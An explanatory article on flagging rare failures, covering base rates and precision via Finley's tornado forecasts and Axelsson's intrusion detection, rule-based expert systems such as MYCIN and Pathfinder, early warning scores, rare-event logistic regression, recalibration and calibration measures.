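# Calibrated probability scores and hard rule triggers for flagging rare failures

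## What makes rare failures hard to flag?

A *monitor* is a system that watches a process and flags possible failures. Weather services use monitors to watch for tornadoes, hospitals for patients whose condition is about to collapse, network administrators for break-ins, and AI developers for models that misbehave after release. These events do great harm but are rare, so nearly every case a monitor examines is harmless. Much of the difficulty in flagging them comes from that imbalance.

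Designers can build one in two basic ways. A *rule trigger* is a condition, written in advance, that raises an alarm whenever it is met. Home carbon monoxide alarms work this way. Under the UL Standards & Engagement standard, an alarm sounds when the gas exceeds 70 parts per million for an hour, 150 for ten minutes, or 400 for four minutes. Lighting a gas stove meets none of these conditions, so it doesn't set off the alarm.

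A *probability score* is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a case is or will become a failure. The chance of rain in a weather forecast is a similar estimate. *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) explains that when the US National Weather Service forecasts a 30% chance of rain, it means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at one particular point during a stated period, typically twelve hours. Readers decide for themselves whether that chance is high enough to carry an umbrella. To turn a score into an alarm, someone must choose a *threshold*, the score at or above which the alarm sounds.

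The *base rate* is the share of all monitored cases that are failures. It doesn't depend on the monitor, but it largely determines how likely an alarm is to be correct. People have known this since at least 1884, though they have at times forgotten it.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May of that year, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in tornado forecasting, which Murphy (1996) reconstructs in *The Finley Affair*. Twice a day, Finley studied the latest surface weather maps and declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States either favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. A "favourable" forecast counted as correct if a funnel cloud appeared inside the district during the forecast period. The pooled results for the three months form a two-by-two table, with the forecasts in the rows and the weather in the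 columns.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No alarm | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The base rate here is 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%. Four other ratios from the same table describe how well Finley did:

- Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right: (28 + 2,680) / 2,803 = 96.6%.
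- Hit rate, the share of real tornadoes that Finley flagged: 28 / 51 = 55%.
- False positive rate, the share of harmless cases that he flagged: 72 / 2,752 = 2.6%.
- Precision, the share of his alarms that were real tornadoes: 28 / 100 = 28%.

Finley published percentages of the first kind. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert called Finley's method a "serious fallacy" because it treated predicting a tornado and predicting none as equally difficult, even though tornadoes almost never occurred.

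Finley had some skill. His 100 alarms produced 28 hits, and Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that placing them at random would have produced about 2. Stephenson also considers a policy in which Finley withdraws about half of his tornado forecasts by tossing a coin after each one. Ranking these policies by accuracy gives an awkward result.

| Policy | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Hit rate | Precision |
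|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's forecasts | 28 | 72 | 96.6% | 55% | 28% |
| Half the alarms withdrawn by coin toss | 14 | 37 | 97.4% | 27% | 27% |
| 100 alarms at random | 2 | 98 | 94.8% | 4% | 2% |
| Never a tornado | 0 | 0 | 98.2% | 0% | no alarms |

Discarding half of Finley's tornado warnings at random makes his forecasts more accurate, and discarding all of them improves accuracy further. Accuracy counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equal errors, so withdrawing an alarm raises expected accuracy whenever that alarm is more likely wrong than right, as most of Finley's were. For a rare and severe failure, an alarm with a 28% chance of being right may well be worth having, even though it lowers expected accuracy.

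Stephenson warns readers not to confuse the false alarm ratio with the false alarm rate, which is another name for the false positive rate. In CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page on forecast verification, the false alarm ratio is 72%, because 72 of the 100 alarms were false. The false alarm rate is 2.6%, because it divides the same 72 false alarms by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. A monitor advertised with a false positive rate under 3% may therefore still raise mostly false alarms.

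Finley's critics proposed other ways to score his forecasts. Gilbert left out the correct negatives and divided the hits by all occasions on which a tornado occurred or was forecast, which gives 28 / 123, or 23%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false positive rate from the hit rate and got 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle doubted that averaging success over such different kinds of prediction could produce anything of value, and the table above gives his doubt some support.

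Rarity also makes the hit rate hard to estimate precisely. Finley's 55% is based on only 51 tornadoes. If they are treated as independent events, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 41% to 68%, whereas the false positive rate, based on 2,752 cases, has a margin of about half a percentage point either way. The counts are also unreliable. According to Murphy, Finley considered his network of some 800 reporting stations too thin to cover the districts, so some of the 72 "false alarms" may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

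### How the base rate sets precision

Someone who hears an alarm wants to know the precision, which is the probability that an alarm indicates a real failure. Tests of a monitor more often yield the hit rate and the false positive rate, because testers can measure the first on known failures and the second on known harmless cases. Bayes' rule relates these two rates to precision.

Write *b* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false positive rate. Out of *N* cases, *bN* are failures, and the monitor flags *H* of those, which makes *bHN* true alarms. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* cases are harmless, and the monitor flags *F* of those, which makes (1 − *b*)*FN* false alarms. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms, and *N* cancels:

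precision = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

With Finley's values this becomes 0.0182 × 0.549 / (0.0182 × 0.549 + 0.9818 × 0.0262), which is 0.28, as it should be.

If tornadoes had been ten times rarer and Finley had kept the same hit rate and false positive rate, he would have needed about 28,030 forecasts to encounter 51 tornadoes. He would still have caught 28 of them, but with about 732 false alarms instead of 72, so his precision would have fallen from 28% to 3.7%. Another tenfold drop in tornado frequency would have reduced it to about 0.4%, or one real tornado in more than 260 alarms. Peirce's measure would have stayed at 0.523 throughout because it doesn't depend on the base rate. It is therefore a reasonable measure of the forecaster's ability but a poor guide to whether people should take shelter when he predicts a tornado.

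The same relation is simpler in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a failure by *H*/*F*, which is about 21 for Finley. Before an alarm, the odds of a tornado were 1 to 54, and after it they were 21 to 54, or 28 to 72. If the odds start at 1 to 549, an alarm raises them only to 21 to 549, or about 1 to 26. To make even half of the alarms real at that lower base rate, Finley would have had to cut his false positive rate from 2.6% to 0.1% without losing any hits.

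### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The best-known modern statement of the problem comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, because in a population of a million the test flags 99 of the 100 sick people and 9,999 of the healthy ones. Most people guess far higher because they ignore the base rate.

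Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It writes a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) each day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering the hit rate to a more realistic 70% would only reduce precision to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to one in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%, even with a perfect hit rate. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and calculates that this higher false positive rate would produce 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He expects that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

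On this argument, an intrusion detector's usefulness depends much more on avoiding false alarms than on recognising attacks. Axelsson compared published test results with his requirement and found that several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, only between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms would point to a real intrusion. A few detectors came close to the requirement. He used the most favourable figure wherever a study gave a range, and some of the tests used simulated traffic, so results in the field could well have been worse.

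The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are open to dispute, and Axelsson calls his probabilities subjective. The assumption about what counts as a case is especially important. If the monitor judged a whole day of one user's activity instead of each event, and each intrusion ran through a different account, the base rate would rise from 2 in 100,000 to about 2 in 24. False alarms would still be a problem, because a full day offers many more chances for harmless activity to look odd, which would raise the false positive rate per case. Readers therefore need to know what counts as a case to interpret either rate.

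By contrast, intrusions in Axelsson's installation are so rare that when there is no alarm, there is almost certainly no intrusion, whatever the detector's hit rate. When Finley forecast no tornado, he was right 99.1% of the time, but always forecasting no tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. A long run without alarms or failures is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works.

### A score with a fixed threshold is a rule

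This arithmetic applies however a monitor produces its alarms, and the two designs are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Household smoke alarms measure either how smoke scatters or blocks light or how it changes the ionisation of air in a small chamber (UL, 2014). Both measurements are matters of degree, but both types of alarm sound when the reading reaches a set threshold. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, treats this step from graded evidence to a yes or no as common to many diagnostic tasks.

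The logic is the same when a model's estimate replaces the smoke reading. "Sound the alarm if the estimated probability of failure is 0.02 or more" is still a rule trigger, because the condition is written in advance, even though its input is a probability. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) writes the decision as a function κ(*x*; τ) of the case *x* and the threshold τ, and the decision's value depends on what turns out to be true. Once somebody fixes τ, the monitor has a single two-by-two table like Finley's. Changing τ changes the table, and hits and false alarms generally rise or fall together. The right τ depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Many real systems feed a learned score into a fixed cutoff or use a handwritten rule to decide which cases get a score at all, so calling a whole system "rule-based" or "probabilistic" can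 be misleading.

Handwritten rules and statistical models still differ partly in how they combine evidence. Each condition in a rule either holds or fails, so several near misses do not trigger an alarm unless the rule's author included that combination. A statistical model can combine many weak signs into a high estimate.

A hard trigger also discards information that a probability score would show to the reader. Marsh's example map gives the chance of rain as 20% at Bowling Green, 41% at Louisville and 43% at Lexington. A rain alarm with its threshold at 42% would sound only in Lexington, so Louisville would get the same message as Bowling Green despite being just two points short of Lexington. With the percentages, a reader in Louisville can see the difference and wait for the next forecast before deciding. The percentages are useful only if it rains on about 41% of the occasions given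 41% (calibration) and rainier occasions tend to get higher scores (discrimination).

Systems also differ in who sets the threshold. For carbon monoxide alarms, a technical committee of regulators, researchers, manufacturers and fire-service experts sets it. That seems right for a sleeping household, because everybody needs the same response and nobody is awake to weigh the odds. In intrusion detection, whoever writes a signature (a written description of a known attack) sets the threshold less visibly, by wording the signature broadly or narrowly, whereas some of the statistical tools in Axelsson's review gave operators a continuous output and let them choose the threshold. *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), an essay from Vanderbilt University's biostatistics department, objects to building the threshold into the model at all, because this "usurps the decision maker in specifying costs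 of wrong decisions". The objection is strongest where the consequences of a wrong decision differ between users or change over time.

People who cannot change an alarm's threshold sometimes disable the alarm instead. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), people have disabled as many as 20 percent of the smoke alarms installed in American homes, often because cooking causes frequent false alarms.

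## How do rule-based and statistical warning systems reach a verdict?

A smoke alarm compares one reading with one threshold, but most monitors have to combine several observations. In a rule-based system, someone decides beforehand which combinations trigger a warning. A statistical model instead weights each observation using past cases, some of which ended in failure.

### Chaining rules

An *expert system* is a program that reaches conclusions by chaining if-then rules taken from human experts. It consists of the rules, a store of known facts, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to the facts. Suppose a factory watches over a motor's cooling system with three rules:

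1. If the pump is running and the coolant pressure is low, the coolant is leaking.
2. If the coolant is leaking and the motor temperature is rising, the motor is about to overheat.
3. If the motor is about to overheat, raise the alarm.

*Forward chaining* starts from the facts. Sensors report that the pump is running, the pressure is low and the temperature is rising. The first two facts satisfy rule 1, so the engine adds "the coolant is leaking" to its stored facts. Rule 2 now applies, and its conclusion triggers rule 3. The engine stops when no rule adds anything new.

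*Backward chaining* starts from the conclusion. The engine finds a rule that ends in an alarm, rule 3, then works back through rule 2 to rule 1, which depends on the pump and the pressure gauge. If the pressure is normal, the engine can stop without checking the temperature. This saves effort when each observation requires a laboratory test or a doctor's time, for example. Forward chaining suits sensors that report continuously anyway.

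Given the same rules and facts, both methods reach the same verdict here. Neither treats a nearly met condition as partly met, so if the pressure is just above the cutoff for "low", the alarm stays off however hot the motor gets. An engineer can at least trace the chain of rules afterwards and find the condition that wasn't met.

### Certainty factors

Rule 1's conclusion should be less certain, since a faulty gauge also gives a low reading. Many rules in MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers built in the early 1970s, had similarly uncertain conclusions. MYCIN used about 600 rules and backward chaining to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. Under one rule, rod-shaped, gram-negative bacteria in the blood of a patient with serious burns counted as weak evidence, with a strength of 0.4, that the organism was *Pseudomonas*.

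The 0.4 is a *certainty factor*. It runs from −1, when the evidence disproves a conclusion, to 1, when the evidence proves it, and it measures how much the evidence should change one's belief. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them as

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

Factors of 0.4 and 0.5 give a total of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Each further rule adds its factor times the difference between the current total and 1, so another factor of 0.5 brings the total to 0.85.

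Evidence can also conflict. Heckerman (2013), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, takes a person who likes parties, which supports "extrovert" at 0.8, and solo backpacking, which counts against it at −0.5. MYCIN adds the two factors and divides by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values, which gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Along a chain it multiplies. If being an extrovert supports "does social work" at 0.4, the party-goer's factor for social work is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. (Heckerman did this work in the 1980s; 2013 is the year his papers went online.)

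MYCIN's creators, Shortliffe and Buchanan, defined a supporting factor as the share of the distance to certainty that the evidence covers. Heckerman showed that this definition doesn't fit their formula for combining factors. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 40%. A factor of 0.7 raises it to 82%, and a factor of −0.5 then halves it to 41%. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%. MYCIN's formula gives the same result in either order, so it can't match the definition.

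He then looked for a quantity based on probabilities that behaves as the formula does, and found the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The *H*/*F* by which an alarm multiplies the odds of a failure is one such ratio. A supporting factor *c* corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *c*). For example, factors of 0.4 and 0.5 become ratios of 1.67 and 2, and their product, 3.33, converts back to a factor of 0.7.

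The two readings give very different results for rare failures. If a failure has a base rate of 0.1% and a rule has a certainty factor of 0.9, the rule raises the probability to 90% under the original definition. Under the likelihood-ratio reading, it multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the probability to about 1%.

The likelihood-ratio interpretation also depends on the strong assumption that all the evidence for a hypothesis is *conditionally independent*, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Among real leaks, for example, a low reading on one gauge must not make any reading on another more or less likely, and the same must hold when there is no leak. Two gauges on one pipe clearly violate this assumption. If each has a factor of 0.6, the formula gives a combined factor of 0.84 for what is nearly a single observation.

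The assumption also usually fails when there are more than two possible explanations. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013) gives an example with three urns, one holding only black balls, one only white, and one equal numbers of both. Someone draws balls from one urn, putting each back before drawing the next. If the first ball is black, the chance that the urn is the mixed one stays at one in three. If a black ball follows a white one, the urn must be the mixed one. The rule "if black, then mixed urn" therefore needs a factor of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but MYCIN allows only one factor per rule.

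### What Pathfinder found

The choice of inference method seemed to make a noticeable difference in Pathfinder, an expert system for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes. According to *A Combination of Cutset Conditioning with Clique-Tree Propagation in the Pathfinder System* (Suermondt, 2013), its developers turned to probability and decision theory after early failures with if-then rules and non-probabilistic scores. At one point they switched the program to Bayes' theorem without telling the pathologist who had supplied its knowledge. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" MYCIN's developers, by contrast, had found that altering the certainty factors barely affected its performance, and some researchers had argued that the choice of inference method made little difference in large systems generally.

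The formal comparison is in Heckerman (2013), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*. A trainee pathologist recorded what she saw under the microscope in 26 difficult cases, two of which Heckerman later dropped. Three methods then calculated a degree of belief in each of 51 diseases, all from the same expert's probability estimates:

- *Simple Bayes* assumed that the features were independent among patients with the same disease.
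- *Odds-likelihood* assumed in addition that they were independent among patients without that disease, as MYCIN's certainty factors require.
- *Naive Dempster–Shafer*, loosely inspired by a theory of belief that was popular at the time, combined evidence with MYCIN's *a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

The expert rated each set of beliefs from 0 to 10. Heckerman also measured the harm of wrong diagnoses in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. He compared them with the diagnosis best for the patient according to the expert's own probabilities.

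| Method | Expert's rating | Cases matching the benchmark | Average cost of errors (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

Using the worst method instead of simple Bayes was equivalent to accepting an extra one-in-100 risk of death.

I would be a mistake to blame MYCIN's formula alone for this.

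The formula is meant to combine changes in belief, but the Pathfinder version used the probability of a disease given each feature. That probability already includes the disease's base rate, so the base rate counted again with every feature. For a disease with a base rate of 10%, ten unrelated features would produce a belief of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, before rescaling. A feature that ruled the disease out entered the formula as zero and left the belief unchanged, which Heckerman suspected did even more harm.

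The gap between the other two methods is less certain. It appears only in the expert's ratings, with a significance level of 0.07, and the same expert supplied the probabilities and judged the results. Heckerman warned against extending the findings beyond lymph nodes, but they do show that the inference method can matter. In 5 of the 24 cases the expert preferred the odds-likelihood result to that of simple Bayes, apparently because simple Bayes had counted overlapping features as separate evidence and produced probabilities that were too extreme.

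### Adding up points

Hospitals often combine evidence in a simpler way. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) helps staff notice patients who are deteriorating. *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a chart from the Royal College of Physicians, assigns 0 to 3 points each for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, with more points for readings further from normal. According to Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*, a patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2 points, so the maximum is 20.

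Two further charts from the college, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) and *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), show which scores trigger a clinical response and what that response should be.

| Trigger | Risk | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 0 | Low | Routine checks at least every 12 hours |
| Total of 1–4 | Low | Checks at least every 4–6 hours; a nurse decides whether to do more |
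| 3 points for any one sign | Low to medium | Hourly checks; the medical team reviews the patient |
| Total of 5–6 | Medium | Hourly checks; urgent assessment by a clinician or team |
| Total of 7 or more | High | Urgent or emergency response by a team with critical care skills |

A patient who scores 1 point on each of five signs has a total of 5 and gets an urgent assessment, although no single reading is alarming. Another patient scores 3 points on one sign and none on the rest. A total of 3 would ordinarily mean a check every few hours, but the single-sign trigger brings hourly checks and a medical review. Researchers disagree about how much weight a single sign deserves. *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (2015) favours the total, while *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* claims better results from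 single signs.

A NEWS total is not a probability. The charts give the response to a total of 5, but not the share of patients with that total who go on to deteriorate.

### Logistic regression and boosted trees

Logistic regression also adds up points, but it calculates them from past cases and converts the total into a probability. The total is the log-odds of failure, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

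log-odds = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is an observation and each β is its weight. The intercept β₀ is the log-odds when every *x* is zero. The probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

Suppose the intercept for the factory is −7, a rising temperature adds 3 and low pressure adds 2. With neither sign, the probability of overheating is 0.09%. It is 1.8% with a rising temperature alone and 12% with both signs. The inputs can also be actual readings instead of yes-or-no conditions. A pressure just above the old cutoff then contributes almost as much as one just below it.

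Adding log-odds amounts to multiplying odds, so the arithmetic resembles that of certainty factors under the likelihood-ratio reading. Heckerman traces the idea to C. S. Peirce, one of Finley's critics, who in 1878 called the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence". An expert who supplies certainty factors judges each rule separately, whereas logistic regression fits all its weights together, by finding the values that make the outcomes in the training data most probable. If two gauges on one pipe both respond to a leak, the fit divides the weight between them.

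Plain logistic regression still assumes that each observation adds a fixed amount, whatever the others are. If heat is dangerous only when the pressure is low, somebody must add that combination by hand. *Boosted trees* can find it in the data. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pressure is below 2 bar, with a number at the end of each path. Boosting builds many small trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. Each path is an if-then rule whose conditions and cutoffs come from the data. A model with hundreds of trees is harder to follow than a chain of three rules.

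### Correcting for an enriched training set

Training data is expensive to collect when failures are rare. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, use the example of war between countries, with a data set of 303,814 records, each covering one pair of countries in one year. Only 1,042 of the records, or 0.34%, are of pairs at war. Most of the peaceful records add very little information, because war was never likely between countries such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia. King and Zeng therefore recommend keeping every record of war and a random sample of the peaceful records, rarely more than two to five times as many. This can save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data.

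A model trained on such a sample gives probabilities that are far too high, because failures are much more common in the sample than in the world. For logistic regression the remedy is exact in large samples. If τ is the true base rate and ȳ is the share of failures in the training set, subtract this amount from the intercept:

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

Suppose failures make up 50% of the training set but only 0.1% of real cases. The correction is ln(999 × 1), or 6.91. A raw score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20. Subtracting 6.91 leaves log-odds of −4.71, which is odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

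| Raw score | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

An operator who read the raw score of 0.9 as a probability would expect nine failures in every ten such cases but find about one in a hundred. The correction subtracts the same amount from every case's log-odds, so the raw scores already ranked the cases correctly. A threshold on the raw score could therefore work well, as long as nobody read the score as a probability.

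The correction requires an accurate value of τ. If the true base rate were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the raw score of 0.9 would correspond to a probability of about 0.09%. The failures and the harmless cases must also each be sampled at random. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of the whole population, since the patients also differ in their readiness to see a doctor and get the right tests. Changing the intercept cannot correct for that difference.

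They also describe weighting the cases during training as an alternative. Each failure gets a weight of τ/ȳ and each harmless case gets (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ), or 0.002 and 1.998 in this example. Weighting uses the data slightly less efficiently but works better when the model has the wrong form.

*Oversampling* means copying the recorded failures in a training set until they make up a larger share of the data, say half. King and Zeng's algebra implies that this damages calibration in the same way. At a true base rate of 0.1%, copying failures up to 50% inflates the odds 999-fold. The algebra also implies that oversampling hardly improves the ranking from logistic regression, because if the model has the right form and enough data, the weights other than the intercept come out much the same with or without the copies. The same subtraction can repair the probabilities, but it is less dependable when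 engineers create synthetic failures by blending real ones, because these are no longer a random sample of failures.

King and Zeng show that a shortage of failures causes the opposite error: even without enrichment, logistic regression tends to give rare events probabilities that are too low. With so few failures, the training set probably lacks the mildest-looking ones, so the model places the boundary between harmless and dangerous too far towards danger. For a model in which only the intercept is unknown, their approximation puts the error in the log-odds at roughly −1/(2 × the number of failures). Five failures would make the odds about 10% too low, and 200 would make them about 0.25% too low.

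The number of failures therefore matters more than their share, as Allison also argues in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012). He considers 20 events among 1,000 cases a problem but 2,000 among 100,000 adequate, although the share is 2% in both. Twenty failures might be enough to estimate one unknown intercept, but not to fit a model with many weights. King and Zeng also offer a correction for this error. The University of Notre Dame course notes *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* report that it overcorrects somewhat in samples below about 200, and recommend penalised likelihood, a fitting method that restrains extreme weights. For most monitors, the choice between these methods matters less than the enrichment, which can distort the odds by a factor of hundreds.

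### Recalibrating a score against outcomes

The intercept correction corrects a distortion of known size. Often the distortion in a model's scores is unknown, and the only way to correct them is to compare them with outcomes in a separate set of labelled cases.

*Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression with the raw score *s* as its only input, so the new probability is 1/(1 + e^(−(*As* + *B*))). It estimates only two numbers. *B* shifts all the scores up or down, and *A* stretches them apart or squeezes them together. If *s* is the raw log-odds, then *A* = 1 and *B* = −6.91 reproduce the correction in the example above. An overconfident model would need an *A* below 1.

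*Isotonic regression* does not assume a smooth S-shaped curve, only that the probability never falls as the score rises. For example, suppose six cases, in order of increasing score, have outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 marks a failure. The third case failed and the fourth did not, so the method pools them and gives each their average. The recalibrated probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A weakness of the method is that it can assign a probability of 100% from only two cases, as it does here. Isotonic regression can correct distortions that Platt scaling misses, but it needs many more labelled failures to do so reliably.

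In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of recalibration using records of 157,323 admissions to two hospitals in South Korea and one in Boston. They trained three neural networks, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) and a logistic regression on data from one Korean hospital, then recalibrated the scores at each site with isotonic regression. Their measure was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

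| Type of model | Reduction in Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|
| Neural networks | 76–94% |
| XGBoost | 32–89% |
| Logistic regression | 49–88% |

Reductions of this size mean that the raw scores were very poor probabilities, which can cause false alarms. In a simulation of continuous monitoring with a threshold of 0.5, the network that had ranked patients best in the initial test flagged more than 98.6% of the patients who never developed a kidney injury. It needed a much higher threshold to be usable.

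The results probably overstate how well recalibration would work for rare failures. Kidney injury occurred in 5–11% of these admissions, so each large site had thousands of examples. Lee and colleagues also fitted the correction at each hospital using that hospital's own outcomes, which a newly installed monitor wouldn't yet have. They held out a fifth of the data at a time for testing, but the study was retrospective. Its listed affiliations include AITRICS, a company in Seoul.

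Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking, because neither method moves a lower-scoring case above a higher-scoring one. In the same study, the probability that XGBoost scored a random patient with kidney injury above a random patient without it was 0.90 at the hospital where it was trained, 0.82 at the other Korean hospital and 0.69 in Boston. The Boston hospital would need a different model, and the neural networks did much better there when they predicted at the time of onset.

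### Expertise, labelled failures and upkeep

People who understand how a failure would happen can write a rule before the first one occurs. A statistical model needs recorded and labelled failures, often hundreds of them. A rule may be the only option for a new kind of failure, or for one so severe that people can't wait for examples.

Expert knowledge is also hard to collect. MYCIN took five or six years to develop. Its builders asked experts questions such as how strongly a finding confirmed a disease, and Heckerman objected that people could interpret such questions quite differently. Pathfinder's expert insisted that he could judge how often a disease produced a feature much more reliably than how strongly the feature pointed to the disease. Experts can thus supply probabilities as well as rules, and Pathfinder calculated probabilities without being trained on any labelled cases. Rules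 can also come from data, as they do in boosted trees.

Heckerman and Horvitz accept that engineers can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others when rules hold without exception, but not when rules are uncertain. In an example they borrow, a neighbour tells Mr. Holmes that his burglar alarm is ringing. He hurries home, then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. An earthquake has set off the alarm before, so the ringing is now much weaker evidence of a burglary. The certainty factor for "if the alarm rings, there is a burglary" therefore depends on whether the system also knows about earthquakes. If engineers add an earthquake rule, the program will still run, but the old certainty factor will no longer mean what the expert intended.

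Hard triggers avoid that problem, but their false alarms add up. Twenty triggers that each flag a different 0.1% of harmless cases will together flag 2% of them. When failures are rare, that is enough false alarms to far outnumber the real failures. Someone therefore has to review the whole set of triggers from time to time, even if each one is sound.

A statistical model needs fresh labelled cases whenever the base rate or the population changes. If only the base rate has changed, correcting the intercept may be enough. If the signs of failure have changed, engineers must retrain the model, but failures prevented by earlier warnings can bias the new training data. For example, when a doctor acts on a warning and prevents a kidney injury, the hospital's records show a high score followed by no injury. Unless the training data account for the treatment, the retrained model will underestimate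 the risk in patients with the same warning signs.

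## How are calibration and discrimination measured when failures are rare?

To tell whether recalibrating or retraining a monitor helped, engineers have to check calibration and discrimination separately, because a monitor can do well on one and badly on the other. The UCSF textbook chapter *Risk Predictions* illustrates this with three fictitious laboratories that estimate the risk of a cancer returning within five years. Bleakhaus and PolyANA sort the same 300 patients into the same three groups of 100 but state different risks. AgnoSIA gives every patient a 20% risk.

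| Group | Bleakhaus | PolyANA | AgnoSIA | Cancer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 50% | 25% | 20% | 33 of 100 |
| Middle | 35% | 10% | 20% | 17 of 100 |
| Low risk | 20% | 5% | 20% | 11 of 100 |

### Comparing stated risks with outcomes

A *reliability diagram* plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis against the observed share of failures on the vertical axis. Points from a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Bleakhaus's points lie below it, since only 33% of the patients in its 50% group relapsed, and PolyANA's lie above it. AgnoSIA has a single point almost exactly on the diagonal, at a stated 20% and an observed 20.3%.

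*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Analysts group the cases by score and find the gap between the average stated probability and the observed share of failures in each group. They average these gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Bleakhaus's gaps are 17, 18 and 9 percentage points, so its ECE is 14.7 points. PolyANA's is 7 and AgnoSIA's is 0.3. AgnoSIA does best by this measure, but its forecasts don't help a doctor decide which patients need chemotherapy.

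ECE doesn't show whether the stated risks are too high or too low. The guide to CalibrationCurves, a statistics package, describes two measures that do. Both come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the stated probabilities:

log-odds of failure = α + ζ × log-odds of the stated probability

Platt scaling uses the same regression to correct scores, but here it only measures their miscalibration. The *calibration slope* is ζ. A slope below 1 means the model's probabilities are too extreme, so it overstates high risks and understates low ones. To find the *calibration intercept*, analysts fix the slope at 1 and fit α alone. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk on average. The model in the earlier example, trained on 50% failures when the true base rate was 0.1%, would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of −6.91.

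An error in the slope matters most for very small probabilities. If the slope is 0.8 and α is zero, cases with a stated risk of 50% fail half the time, but cases with a stated risk of 1 in 10,000 fail about six times as often as stated.

### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score is a mean squared error, so it responds to both calibration and discrimination. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who reconstructed Finley's experiment, showed how to separate the two. Suppose *n*ₖ of the *N* cases have a stated probability of *f*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ of them turn out to be failures. With *b* as the base rate,

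Brier score = Σ*n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²/*N* − Σ*n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *b*)²/*N* + *b*(1 − *b*)

The first term, *reliability*, is the squared calibration error, so a smaller value is better despite the name. The second term, *resolution*, grows as the groups' failure rates move away from the base rate. The third, *uncertainty*, depends only on the base rate. The formula is exact when every case in a group has the same stated probability. If a group contains a range of probabilities, small extra terms appear.

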